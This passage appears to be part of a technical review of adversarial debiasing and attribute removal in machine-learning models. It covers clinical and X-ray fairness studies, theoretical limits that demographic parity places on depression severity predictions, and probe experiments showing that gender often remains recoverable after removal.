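The attackers were trained only on the ordinary network's representation and were not retrained on the others, as in Wang and colleagues' test of speaker identification. The last column suggests that this explains much of the apparent protection, because the attackers did no better than chance on that network even though it was not trained to hide age, gender or ethnicity. Rohanian and colleagues' results show that an intruder with an outdated attacker would fail, but an intruder who could train a new one might still succeed.

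They also trained networks on patients of one gender and tested them on the other. The adversary changed the AUROC by less than 0.002 in either direction. We can't conclude much from this about hiding gender, because a gender adversary has nothing to learn when all the training patients have the same gender.

Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, aimed at fairness instead. They describe adversarial debiasing as untried in a clinical context, although Pfohl and colleagues had published their heart disease model more than four years earlier. Like Pfohl and colleagues, they gave the adversary the predicted probability and the true label, to encourage equalized odds. They also added the ratio L_Y / L_A to the predictor's loss, a term that shrinks as the predictor improves and the adversary gets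 worse.

The training data covered 114,957 Oxford patients from before the pandemic and 701 with confirmed COVID-19. The test data covered 72,223 patients, 4,600 of them infected, from a later wave in Oxford and from three outside hospital groups. The table shows how much the sensitivity (the share of infected patients detected) and the false positive rate varied across ethnic groups, as standard deviations in percentage points.

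| Hospital group | Patients | Sensitivity, without → with adversary | False positive rate, without → with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, second wave | 22,857 | 3.87 → 2.24 | 5.74 → 5.39 |
| Portsmouth | 37,896 | 4.90 → 4.80 | 3.61 → 3.61 |
| Birmingham | 10,293 | 9.85 → 9.75 | 5.10 → 3.87 |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 | 9.64 → 9.54 | 10.39 → 9.70 |

The spread in sensitivity narrowed clearly in Oxford, where the training data came from, but by only 0.1 percentage points in each outside group. False positive rates became noticeably more similar only in Birmingham. Yang, Soltan and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "demonstrably improved" equalized odds, which overstates the results outside Oxford.

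Some of the groups are also very small. Birmingham had 41 Chinese patients, and at the hospital's overall infection rate only about two of them would have had COVID-19. One more missed case could then lower that group's sensitivity by 50 percentage points, far more than any difference in the table.

Accuracy hardly changed. The AUROC stayed the same in Bedfordshire, rose slightly in Oxford and fell by at most 0.010 elsewhere. Both versions detected between 84% and 87% of infected patients at every site, below the 90% that the researchers had set the threshold to achieve. The researchers lost less accuracy than Pfohl and colleagues did, but they also improved fairness less.

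Yang, Soltan and colleagues also trained a second adversary to predict the hospital instead of the patient's ethnicity. They pooled patients from all four hospital groups and tested on 37,577 of them. The spread in sensitivity between hospitals fell from 2.00 to 1.73 percentage points, and the AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.902. Every hospital in this test had also contributed training data, so the result doesn't show what would happen at a new one.

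### Do fair X-ray models stay fair at other hospitals?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, addressed that question by training 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and testing them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models predicted whether an X-ray showed an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or no abnormality. The study compared six training methods, including two that used an adversary, one to encourage marginal invariance and the other to encourage class-conditional invariance.

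They measured unfairness as the difference in underdiagnosis rates between two groups. They also trained a new classifier on each frozen representation to see how well it could predict age, race or recorded sex. Models whose representations made these attributes easier to predict tended to be less fair. For recorded sex and collapsed lungs, the correlation between predictability and unfairness was 0.59.

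On the Boston images, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Adversarial models removed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. But among models for identifying images with no abnormality, fairer models had larger differences in calibration between groups, with a correlation of −0.73 for recorded sex. The same conflict between equalized odds and calibration appeared in the invented clinic.

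A model's fairness in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on outside images. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak. It was sometimes very strong, with a correlation of 0.98 when the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age.

One ordinary model, trained on X-rays from Stanford, was about equally likely to call ill women and ill men healthy when tested there. On the Boston images, the rate of this error rose by 3.9 percentage points among women but only 0.8 points among men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

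Even so, of the six methods, the adversary trained for marginal invariance had the smallest average gap on outside images across 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and attribute. Choosing the model whose representation encoded the least information about the attribute also worked better than choosing the model that was fairest in Boston. This is the best evidence so far that removing an attribute can help a model stay fair at a new hospital. Yang, Zhang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for these comparisons, but the tests appear to compare 1,000 resampled averages, so the p-values greatly overstate the strength of the evidence from 42 overlapping combinations.

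They add that removal is not always desirable. Sex directly affects the risk of breast cancer, for example, so a model predicting that risk should rely on sex as much as its true effect justifies.

Later papers on X-ray systems report better results. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) trains a model that links X-rays to written text, using an adversary that tries to predict race and gender from the image and text features. Its fairness measures for gender improved by 36% when the model adapted to a task from a few examples and by 32% in transfer learning. *Stride-Net* (2026), which masks parts of the representation, reports more equal results across race and across combinations of race and gender with no loss of accuracy, but only for the task of identifying X-rays with no abnormality. By contrast, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), which includes X-ray experiments with recorded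 sex, argues that removing demographic information can create new bias.

### Small groups and lucky starts

Several clinical studies from 2026 report improvements that could easily be due to chance. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* used gradient reversal to hide patients' ages. On the main test set, the share of diabetic patients over 50 whom the model detected rose by 22 percentage points. That group contained only nine diabetic patients, so the model detected two more of them than before.

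Detection also got worse among patients under 30, and the gap between age groups widened from 10.0 to 21.5 percentage points. Over five random starts, the average gap fell slightly, from 32.8 to 30.3 points, but the results varied by more than that. The researchers had also used the test data to choose λ. They concluded that the method had not solved the fairness problem.

*Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* compares four other methods with adversarial training to remove information about recorded sex. Because the results of adversarial training depend on its random starting point, the researchers trained 100 versions and kept the one with the best combination of accuracy and fairness. If the starting point caused only random differences and the results followed a bell curve, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. A hospital that trained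 the model once should expect an average result.

*Explainable AI for chest radiographs* describes a pneumonia detector trained with balanced batches and an adversary that predicts recorded sex. Each batch contains equal numbers of men with pneumonia, men without it, women with it and women without it. Pneumonia status therefore doesn't help predict sex within a batch, so the adversarial training doesn't push the encoder to remove information about the disease. Because the study used the adversary and the balancing together, any improvement could come from the balancing alone.

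Adversarial training can also hide a protected attribute in one of a model's representations but not in another. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) examined language models that summarise health records and trained an adversary to hide the patient's recorded gender in the representation of the last token, the last piece of text the model read. A new classifier then recovered gender less accurately from that representation, though still better than chance. It could still recover gender almost perfectly from a pooled representation in the same model that the adversary had never received.

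## How does it change the severity predicted for women and for men?

If adversarial training hid gender completely, women and men would have the same distribution of predicted scores, and so the same average. Where women's true scores are higher, as in most of DAIC-WOZ, the model would underestimate depression in women and overestimate it in men, by an average of about one PHQ-8 point each on the training interviews. Nobody appears to have measured this shift in a depression model.

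### From equal representations to equal scores

Madras and colleagues proved that if Z has the same distribution for women and men, any classifier that uses only Z flags both at the same rate. Applying any cut-off to the predicted score gives such a classifier, provided the final network doesn't receive gender separately. The predicted scores must therefore have the same distribution for women and men, including the same average and spread, which is demographic parity for scores.

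### The smallest error that parity allows

Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, derived a lower limit on the errors of any such model. Write μ_W and μ_M for the average true scores of women and men. If the predicted scores have the same distribution in both groups, then

MAE_W + MAE_M ≥ |μ_W − μ_M|

MSE_W + MSE_M ≥ ½(μ_W − μ_M)²

If the average prediction, m, is the same for women and men, their MAEs must add up to at least the gap between their actual average severities, μ_W and μ_M. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in an average of predictions but not in the MAE, so each group's MAE is at least the distance from its actual average to m, and those two distances add up to at least the gap. The two groups' mean squared errors are at least (μ_W − m)² and (μ_M − m)². The sum of these squares is smallest when m is halfway between μ_W and μ_M, where it equals half the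 square of the gap.

Zhao proves a stronger result using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change that turns one set of scores into another. One way to turn women's true scores into men's is to go first to women's predicted scores, then to men's predicted scores, and finally to men's true scores. The middle step requires no change because the two sets of predictions have the same distribution. Each of the other steps requires an average change no larger than that group's MAE, because swapping each person's true and predicted scores is one way to make the change. The two MAEs must therefore add up to at least the distance between the two sets of true scores.

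This version also accounts for differences in spread. In the DAIC-WOZ training interviews, the difference in average scores alone (7.43 for women and 5.59 for men) means that the two MSEs sum to at least 1.7. Women's scores are also more spread out, which raises the minimum to about 2.7.

The limit applies to every algorithm that achieves parity, adversarial or not. It holds even if the recordings contain enough information to predict every score perfectly.

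### An example with a gap of two points

Suppose a clinic sees equal numbers of women and men. Their true scores average 8 for women and 6 for men, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 in each group. Suppose also, as in one of Zhao's examples, that a recording shows only how depressed someone is compared with others of the same gender. A model given both the recording and the person's gender could predict every score exactly. A model given only the recording does best by predicting 7 for the average person of either gender and adjusting up or down from there.

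That model underestimates every woman by 1 point and overestimates every man by 1 point. The MAEs add up to 2, which equals the gap, and the MSEs add up to 2, which is half the square of the gap. Both sums are at their lower limits, so neither sum could be lower in any model with parity.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average true score | 8 | 6 |
| Average predicted score | 7 | 7 |
| True score of 10 or more | 34.5% | 21.2% |
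| Predicted score of 10 or more | 27.4% | 27.4% |

The depressed women the model misses have true scores between 10 and 11. They make up about 7% of all women and a fifth of depressed women. The men it wrongly flags have true scores between 9 and 10 and make up about 6% of all men. The model misses no depressed men and wrongly flags no women, so it fails equalized odds even though it achieves demographic parity.

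If a recording reveals severity directly, so that a woman and a man with the same signs of depression have the same score, an ordinary model could predict everyone correctly without using gender. To produce the shared distribution in the table, however, the encoder would have to detect gender from the voice, then lower the women's predicted scores and raise the men's. A woman and a man who both scored 10 on the questionnaire would receive predictions of 9 and 11. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, by Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, warns that giving two groups identical distributions can require a model to treat similar patients differently because of their group.

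### The likely size of the shift in DAIC-WOZ

In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Koek reports that PHQ-8 scores in the combined training and validation interviews averaged 7.51 for the 63 women and 6.00 for the 79 men. The gap of 1.5 points is a little smaller than the 1.84 points in the training interviews alone.

*Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) finds the shared distribution that adds the least squared error. The method starts with the best possible predictions, which may use gender, and pairs people by their rank within their own group. A woman whose prediction is higher than 80% of women's gets an average of her own prediction and that of the man at the same rank among men, weighted by each group's share of the population. The added MSE is the average squared change in people's predictions. In the invented clinic, this method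 gives the shared average of 7 and an added MSE of 1.

For the 44 women and 63 men in the DAIC-WOZ training set, the shared average would be 6.35. The model would underestimate women's severity by 1.08 points on average and overestimate men's by 0.76. If the best predictions were equally spread in both groups, the overall MSE would rise by about 0.8, which would be easy to miss next to MSEs of 20 or more, like those in Qureshi and colleagues' experiment.

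Predictions shift more for the smaller group. If women made up 90% of the clinic's patients, the best shared average would be 7.8. The model would underestimate women by 0.2 points and overestimate men by 1.8, but the added MSE would be only 0.36, compared with 1 for equal groups. Zhao therefore recommends averaging the two groups' errors with equal weight, regardless of group size.

### What happened when a method removed most of the information

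Parikh and colleagues studied the same problem in classification. They prove four propositions, most of which restate known results in terms of representations:

- Marginal invariance guarantees demographic parity.
- When base rates differ, marginal invariance forces a model to make errors. The share of women it misclassifies plus the share of men it misclassifies is at least the difference between their base rates.
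- Class-conditional invariance guarantees equalized odds.
- Class-conditional invariance survives a change in the groups' base rates, as long as people with the same label in each group otherwise stay the same. Marginal invariance does not.

In the invented clinic, the base rates differ by 13.3 percentage points, and the model misclassifies 7.0% of women and 6.2% of men. Apart from rounding, these two error rates add up to the smallest possible total. When base rates differ, both kinds of invariance also conflict with calibration by group, except in special cases such as a perfect model.

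Parikh and colleagues tested these propositions on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The tabular tasks were predicting income, occupation, local crime, credit default and reoffending. The X-ray tasks were detecting edema (fluid in the lungs) and an enlarged heart. In the main comparison, they widened the difference in base rates between groups by deleting half of the positive examples from the group with the lower rate.

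These results come from training with normalizing flows instead of an adversary, because adversarial training had failed to remove recorded sex from the X-ray representations. Normalizing flows estimate the probability density of each group's representations so that training can bring the densities together. The results therefore show what would happen if recorded sex were removed more successfully than adversarial training managed.

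The table gives the results for predicting whether a person had a high-level occupation from Dutch census records, and for predicting edema. The parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, and the equalized-odds gap is the difference between their error rates.

| Task | Representation | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
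| Dutch census | Marginal invariance | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch census | Class-conditional invariance | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Edema | Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Edema | Marginal invariance | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Edema | Class-conditional invariance | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On the Dutch data, marginal invariance almost eliminated the parity gap but increased the equalized-odds gap sixfold and made the model much less accurate. In the training data, 20% of women and 62% of men had positive labels, so predicting positives at equal rates required many errors. Across the five tabular datasets, marginal invariance lowered the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19.

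Part of this loss came from matching the whole representation. When Parikh and colleagues matched only the distributions of the predicted scores on the Dutch data, the AUROC was 0.81 instead of 0.71. The parity gap was again about 0.01, and the equalized-odds gap was still 0.26. An adversary that receives only the model's output might therefore reduce accuracy less than one that receives Z, but it would still create unequal error rates.

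The edema results are less alarming because marginal invariance barely changed the AUROC and halved the equalized-odds gap. At a moderate strength, it reduced the equalized-odds gap further, to 0.02, and left a parity gap of 0.07. The base rates for edema differed by only about 10 percentage points, and the ordinary model's rates of positive predictions differed by more than equal error rates would require. Moving towards parity therefore made the error rates more equal at first, and less equal only at higher strengths. The results for enlarged hearts followed the same pattern.

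### Calibration errors for women and men

The edema experiment is also a real example of the shift in the invented clinic, with the genders reversed. After the deletions, 20.5% of the women's test images and 30.9% of the men's showed edema. For each group, a model's average predicted probability is the group's base rate plus the model's average error. The calibration error is the typical difference, in percentage points, between the predicted probability and the actual frequency.

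| Representation | Average prediction for women | Average prediction for men | Women's calibration error | Men's calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.5% | 29.6% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Class-conditional invariance | 25.5% | 28.6% | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Marginal invariance | 27.4% | 27.7% | 6.9 | 3.6 |

Marginal invariance made the average predictions for women and men almost identical, but it overestimated women's risk by 6.9 percentage points and underestimated men's by 3.2. In a depression model trained on data in which depression is more common among women, it would instead underestimate women's risk and overestimate men's.

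The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so this problem barely affects it. A study that reports only accuracy and error rates could therefore miss the problem.

### Why class-conditional invariance costs less

Unlike marginal invariance, class-conditional invariance lets the representation keep information about who is depressed even when depression is more common among women. On the Dutch data, the class-conditional model kept most of the gap in positive predictions between women and men, and its AUROC fell by only 0.01.

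The evidence for class-conditional invariance is somewhat inconsistent. An appendix to the paper lists individual training runs with less favourable results than the main comparison. On the Dutch data, the equalized-odds gaps in these runs are 0.06 or 0.07, compared with 0.03 in the main comparison, and are slightly larger than the ordinary model's. On the income data, they are between 0.41 and 0.48, compared with 0.08. The two sets of results may come from different settings, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

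For severity estimation, class-conditional invariance means that women and men with the same true score have the same distribution of predictions. A perfect model meets this condition, so meeting it doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. But real models are imperfect, so the group averages still matter.

Suppose recordings from the invented clinic measure each person's score with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5 for both genders. Half of the variation in this measure is noise, so the best prediction is about halfway between the measured score and the group's average. A model given the patient's gender moves women's predictions towards 8 and men's towards 6, while a model without that information moves everyone's towards 7.

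| Model | Average prediction for women (true average 8) | Average prediction for men (true average 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses gender | 8 | 6 |
| Class-conditional invariance | about 7.5 | about 6.5 |
| Marginal invariance | 7 | 7 |

In this example, class-conditional invariance produces about half the shift that marginal invariance does. The shift would be smaller with better recordings and larger with worse ones. Depression models move their predictions towards the average. Koek found that the predictions of a text model, trained without an adversary, covered a narrower range than the true scores of either women or men.

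### How class-conditional invariance can hide severity

A detection model has only two labels, so matching people within each label ignores how severely depressed they are. In the invented clinic, the average true score is 13.3 for depressed women and 12.8 for depressed men. Below the cut-off, it is 5.2 for women and 4.2 for men. An encoder that gives women and men identical distributions within each label must remove these differences too, so a more severely depressed woman and a less severely depressed man may have the same representation.

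Parikh and colleagues describe this problem but don't measure it. It would matter most if someone trained an encoder for detection and later reused its representations to estimate severity. Using the PHQ-8 score itself as the label would largely avoid the problem, but the adversary would then have to learn from only a few people at each score.

Class-conditional invariance has another advantage when a model moves to a new clinic. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them as the difference in base rates grew. The parity gap of the marginal model rose from 0.02 to 0.19, while the equalized-odds gap of the class-conditional model changed only from 0.05 to 0.03. Base rates vary widely in the depression datasets, so a model that satisfies demographic parity on the training interviews may not satisfy it elsewhere.

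These experiments cover classification only, and the researchers created many of the differences in base rates by deleting examples. The argument that equal representations produce equal distributions of predictions also applies to severity scores, but the measured drawbacks may not carry over.

### Why do some studies report better accuracy?

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) argues that removing protected information is "futile for performance-sensitive IID tasks", meaning tasks where accuracy is the goal and the test data come from the same population as the training data. The best possible model could ignore any information that didn't help, so removing information can't improve it. Yet Qureshi and colleagues reported smaller errors with an adversary, and Kim and colleagues reported much higher F1 scores.

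Zhao's limit doesn't contradict those results, because current models' errors are far above it. On the DAIC-WOZ training averages, the MAEs for women and men must add up to at least 1.84 points under parity. An overall MAE of 3.5, like that of Qureshi and colleagues' adversarial network, corresponds to a total of about 7. A model with errors this large could become more accurate and reach parity at the same time. Zhao also derives a limit for data that no model can predict perfectly, but it subtracts twice the best achievable errors. If even the best model had an MAE of 1 point for each gender, that limit would be below zero for DAIC-WOZ and so wouldn't constrain a model's errors.

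The experiments may also have removed too little gender information for the losses predicted by theory to appear. Qureshi and colleagues' network still processes women and men separately, so its predictions needn't satisfy parity. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how much gender information remained. Parikh and colleagues suspect that many reported benefits come from incomplete removal, because adversarially trained X-ray models in their tests still encoded recorded sex.

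Incomplete removal can help by acting as regularisation, a restriction that stops a network from fitting accidental details of its training data. This matters most when the training set is small. In a test on law students' records, Zhao trained a network with an adversary that estimated the Wasserstein distance between two groups' representations. The table gives averages over five runs. To find the largest gap, compare the share of each group that falls below a given predicted score, and take the biggest difference across all scores.

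| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Largest gap between predicted distributions |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.034 | 0.296 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.116 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.048 |

The error was lowest at a moderate weight and rose again as the predictions approached parity. Zhao suggests that the improvement came from the method's limits on the size of the network's weights, not from fairness itself. The improvement of 0.004 could also be chance, because it is smaller than the variation between runs of the ordinary network. Ravi and colleagues' speaker adversary provides better evidence of regularisation in depression models, since it improved detection even among recordings of women only.

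Removing gender information could also produce a real gain if the training and test populations differ. Jones and colleagues suggest that removal may help then, depending on what causes the bias and how much information about the protected attribute the inputs contain. Voice recordings contain a lot of information about gender. If a model learned from its training data that women score much higher than men, removing this information would help in a test set where they don't.

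The DAIC-WOZ validation interviews are such a test set. Subtracting the training interviews from Koek's figures leaves an average of about 7.7 for the 19 women and 7.6 for the 16 men. A network that had learned the whole training gap of 1.84 points could therefore lower its MSE on these interviews by about 0.8 by ignoring gender. The adversarial network lowered its MSE by 1.87, so this effect could explain less than half of the improvement. If the published errors do come from the validation interviews, it also can't explain why the network that received gender as an input did even better.

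In Kim and colleagues' experiment, gender predicted depression much better in the test set than in the training set, so hiding gender should have made the model perform worse. If the published scores are correct, regularisation is a more plausible explanation for the improvement than the difference between the populations.

### What the depression studies leave out

No study of a depression model appears to report women's and men's average predicted scores both with and without an adversary. The closest evidence is from the earlier DAIC-WOZ detector, whose best version flagged fewer women than were actually depressed and more men than were. This matches the direction of the shift in the invented clinic, but it is the result of one selected version of a detector that doesn't predict severity.

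To reveal the shift, researchers would need to report the average of predicted minus true scores for each gender. RMSE by gender is not enough, because it doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low. For example, the women's RMSE for Koek's text model on the 47 test interviews was 1.21 times the men's, which works out at about 4.6 points for women and 3.8 for men, given the overall RMSE of 4.23.

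If hiding gender in DAIC-WOZ removed the whole training gap, the average predicted severity would fall by about 1.1 points for women and rise by about 0.8 for men, compared with a model that was correct on average for both. With errors as large as those of Koek's model, the difference between the women's and men's averages has a standard error of about 1.2 points on the test interviews. Comparing the two versions of a model on the same people would be more precise, because much of the random error would cancel out. This would require only the predictions researchers already produce when testing their models.

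## Can gender still be recovered after the training?

Gender can usually still be recovered. When researchers trained new classifiers on representations from which an adversary had apparently removed gender, race or recorded sex, the classifiers mostly predicted these attributes better than chance. In a 2026 test on chest X-rays, such classifiers identified recorded sex with an AUROC of about 0.95. Some other methods reduced this almost to chance, but most of them made the diagnosis less accurate.

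### How to run a probe

Researchers probe for gender by freezing the encoder, running recordings through it and training a new classifier on the resulting representations. They then test this classifier on new examples and count any performance above chance as leakage.

The result depends on the kind of probe. Logistic regression adds up the numbers in Z with fixed weights, so it can miss information that shows only in their combinations. Decision trees and small neural networks can find more. Parikh and colleagues used all three kinds and reported the highest score.

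The answer also depends on what accuracy counts as chance. If 80% of the speakers are men, a probe that always predicts "man" is right 80% of the time. Balanced accuracy and AUROC avoid this problem because guessing gives 50% on both. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), an audit of audio models, uses balanced accuracy and repeats each test over several random splits of the data.

For speech data, the probe's training and test sets should have no speakers in common. Otherwise the probe could match a voice to a speaker in the training set and predict gender from that speaker's label.

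The true diagnosis can also help predict gender. In the DAIC-WOZ training interviews, a probe given only the correct diagnosis could reach a balanced accuracy of 58% by predicting "woman" for every depressed person and "man" for everyone else. Researchers therefore have to run the probe separately on people with and without depression to test for class-conditional invariance.

A successful probe is much stronger evidence than a failed one. A probe that correctly identifies the gender of 60% of women and 60% of men labels 60% of women and 40% of men as women, so it is itself a classifier built on Z whose results differ between the two groups by 20 percentage points. A failed probe doesn't establish a limit on this difference, because Madras and colleagues' guarantee depends on the best possible adversary, and another probe might do better.

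The adversary's failure to predict gender is even weaker evidence that gender has been removed. The encoder keeps changing during training to defeat the adversary's current weights, so the adversary always lags behind. Its predictions may be at chance at the end of training only because the encoder has just changed. A probe can be trained for as long as necessary because the encoder is frozen.

### Tweets that still revealed their authors

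Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed how large the difference can be. They trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it had mentioned another user, and used a gradient reversal layer and an adversary to try to hide the author's race, gender or age. The race labels came from a model that used authors' locations and words. Each class had equal numbers from each group, so guessing the attribute would be right 50% of the time, and encoding it would not help with the main task.

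During training, the adversary's accuracy settled at around 50%. The table gives the accuracy of new classifiers trained afterwards.

| Main task | Attribute | Network trained to predict the attribute | Probe, no adversary | Probe, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
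| Mentions | Age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training seemed to have removed gender completely, yet the probe still predicted it at 8.5 points above chance, down from 10.1. The probes had the same architecture and training tweets as the adversary, so they did not succeed by being more powerful.

Elazar and Goldberg also found that the encoder had not removed gender even from the tweets it was trained on. Probes trained and tested on those tweets recovered gender 58.1% of the time. On tweets that the encoder had never processed, a probe for race was correct 59.7% of the time, up from 56.0% before. Rare words may partly explain the probes' success, because the tweets they consistently classified correctly contained rarer words, which the adversary would have had few chances to learn.

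Larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once each reduced the leakage in some cases. Using five adversaries lowered the accuracy of recovering gender to 54.1%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the main task. No setting worked best for every attribute, and none stopped the leakage completely.

### A proof of removal and its conditions

*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) presents a new method and a proof that it converges without leaking demographic information. The method places a small network, the scrubber, after a language model and trains it to make the adversary uncertain instead of wrong. With a different loss on two-class attributes, the adversary ended up giving the opposite answer, and a probe could still recover the attribute.

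The proof requires four conditions:

- The adversary's loss is convex in its weights, meaning roughly that it has the shape of a bowl.
- Training starts from a point where the scrubber's output contains no information about the attribute.
- Training converges.
- The adversary predicts the attribute as well as any classifier could.

It is hard to build an adversary that has a convex loss and can also detect complex traces of an attribute. The experiments used a single-layer adversary, which normally gives a convex loss but can detect only simple traces. A deeper adversary could detect more, but its loss would not be convex.

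The second condition doesn't describe ordinary training either. The paper's example is a scrubber whose weights are all zero. A two-layer network that starts this way can learn only a constant output, because the gradients for its weights are also zero. Adversarial training can also cycle indefinitely instead of converging, even in a model with two weights.

The training still made gender and race harder to recover in the experiments. On one set of tweets, the probe's F1 for gender fell from 68.6 to 48.6, close to the 50 expected from guessing. For race it fell from 81.7 to 58.2, so some information remained. These figures come from one kind of probe, a small neural network with standard settings.

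Removal was also less reliable than the best figures suggest. On the tweets that had both gender and age labels, scrubbing gender alone reduced the F1 for gender only from 69.3 to 64.2. Scrubbing age as well lowered it to 54.4. The language model underneath the scrubber still encoded gender. On the tweets where the scrubber's output gave an F1 of 48.6, the language model's own output gave 62.3. Anyone who reused the language model without the scrubber would get much of the gender information back.

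### Emotion in speech and text

Speech reveals gender more readily than text does. In *Privacy Enhanced Multimodal Neural Representations for Emotion Recognition*, Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2020) trained networks to predict emotion from recordings, transcripts or both, using a gender adversary with gradient reversal. They kept only models whose adversary predicted gender no better than chance on validation data. They then trained a new neural network (the attacker) to predict gender from the models' representations of other recordings, and tested it on representations of the original ones.

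The table gives the attacker's balanced accuracy for models that predict how calm or excited a speaker is. The ranges cover four datasets for speech and two for the other rows.

| Input | No adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 65–70% | 55–57% |
| Text | 61–62% | 52–53% |
| Speech and text | 69–70% | 57–59% |

The adversary removed more than half of the leakage in every row and usually had little effect on emotion recognition. But a typical speech model would probably retain more gender information than these results show, because Jaiswal and Mower Provost had adjusted each speaker's recordings to have the same average and spread in every frequency band. That adjustment removes much of the constant difference between women's and men's voices before the network receives the recordings.

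Raising λ didn't always hide gender better. For speech from one dataset, the attacker's accuracy fell from 61% at λ = 0.5 to 55% at 0.75, then rose to 59% at 1. Using separate adversaries for speech and text, instead of one for their combined representation, lowered the attacker's accuracy by another one or two percentage points. A depression model that combines video, audio and transcripts could also use a separate adversary for each.

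They also tried an adversary that identified the speaker instead of the speaker's gender, but the attacker could still predict gender from the speech models 60% to 65% of the time. Depression detectors trained to hide the speaker's identity, like those of Ravi and colleagues, may therefore still encode gender.

### Chest X-rays

Parikh and colleagues tried one adversary for marginal invariance and another for class-conditional invariance before turning to normalizing flows. They used eight adversarial weights and five random starts. The table shows how well probes identified recorded sex after the adversarial training.

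| Diagnosis | Type of invariance | AUROC for the diagnosis | Probe's AUROC for recorded sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | Marginal | 0.842 | 0.950 |
| Edema | Class-conditional | 0.845 | 0.952 |
| Enlarged heart | Marginal | 0.842 | 0.947 |
| Enlarged heart | Class-conditional | 0.843 | 0.944 |

Probes on the ordinary networks in the same paper reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. If a probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for women and men, an AUROC of 0.98 means it can correctly classify about 92% of each, and 0.95 means about 88%. Adversarial training therefore made little difference to how well probes could identify recorded sex. The normalizing flows lowered the AUROC to about 0.62, or 59% correct, which is a large reduction but not complete removal.

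Even so, the adversarial models treated women and men more equally. For edema, the marginal version had an equalized-odds gap of 0.03, compared with 0.10 for ordinary networks in the main experiment, although the two may have used different selections of images. A smaller gap is therefore not evidence that a network has stopped encoding sex.

The reason is that the final layer doesn't have to use everything in Z. In the ordinary edema network, a probe on the representation identified recorded sex among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.98, while a probe that received only the network's final score reached 0.61. Most of the information about sex never reached the prediction, and training can make predictions fairer by reducing what does reach it. Gaps can also shrink because a model becomes so inaccurate that it gives everyone similar scores.

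### Linear erasure and other methods

Some methods use no adversary and instead edit the representation after training. *BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) describes one, INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict gender and removes the direction in Z that the classifier uses. A later method, LEACE, makes the average representation the same for women and men in one calculation, so a linear classifier can't learn to predict gender from it.

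A nonlinear classifier may still recover gender from Z after linear erasure. Suppose that two numbers in Z are both +1 or both −1 for each woman, equally often, while each man has one +1 and one −1, in either order equally often. Both numbers average zero for women and for men, so linear erasure leaves them unchanged. But their product is +1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

Parikh and colleagues found this kind of leakage when they compared 51 configurations of various methods on edema. The table shows some of their results, with the range across each method's settings.

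| Method | AUROC for edema | Best probe's AUROC for recorded sex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| LEACE | 0.836–0.838 | 0.962–0.963 |
| LEACE on randomly generated nonlinear features | 0.818–0.836 | 0.831–0.905 |
| Several adversaries | 0.812–0.828 | 0.521–0.771 |
| Penalty on differences between the groups' distributions (MMD) | 0.802–0.819 | 0.514–0.650 |
| Penalty on statistical dependence (HSIC) | 0.774–0.818 | 0.521–0.619 |
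| Random noise plus the MMD penalty | 0.804–0.806 | 0.502–0.536 |
| Obliviator, another erasure method | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 |
| Same output for everyone | 0.500 | 0.502 |

LEACE left recorded sex as recoverable as before. With the nonlinear features, linear probes fell almost to chance, but other probes still reached at least 0.83. A researcher who tested only linear probes would have concluded that the removal had worked.

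The methods that reduced gender recovery to near chance lost between about 0.01 and 0.09 of the AUROC for edema. Adding noise stopped working when the researchers ran the same image through the encoder repeatedly, because the noise differs each time and can be averaged away. One approach kept an AUROC of 0.825 to 0.829 and withstood repeated runs, but it released only a score and left the underlying network unchanged. Each of the 51 configurations used a single random start, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

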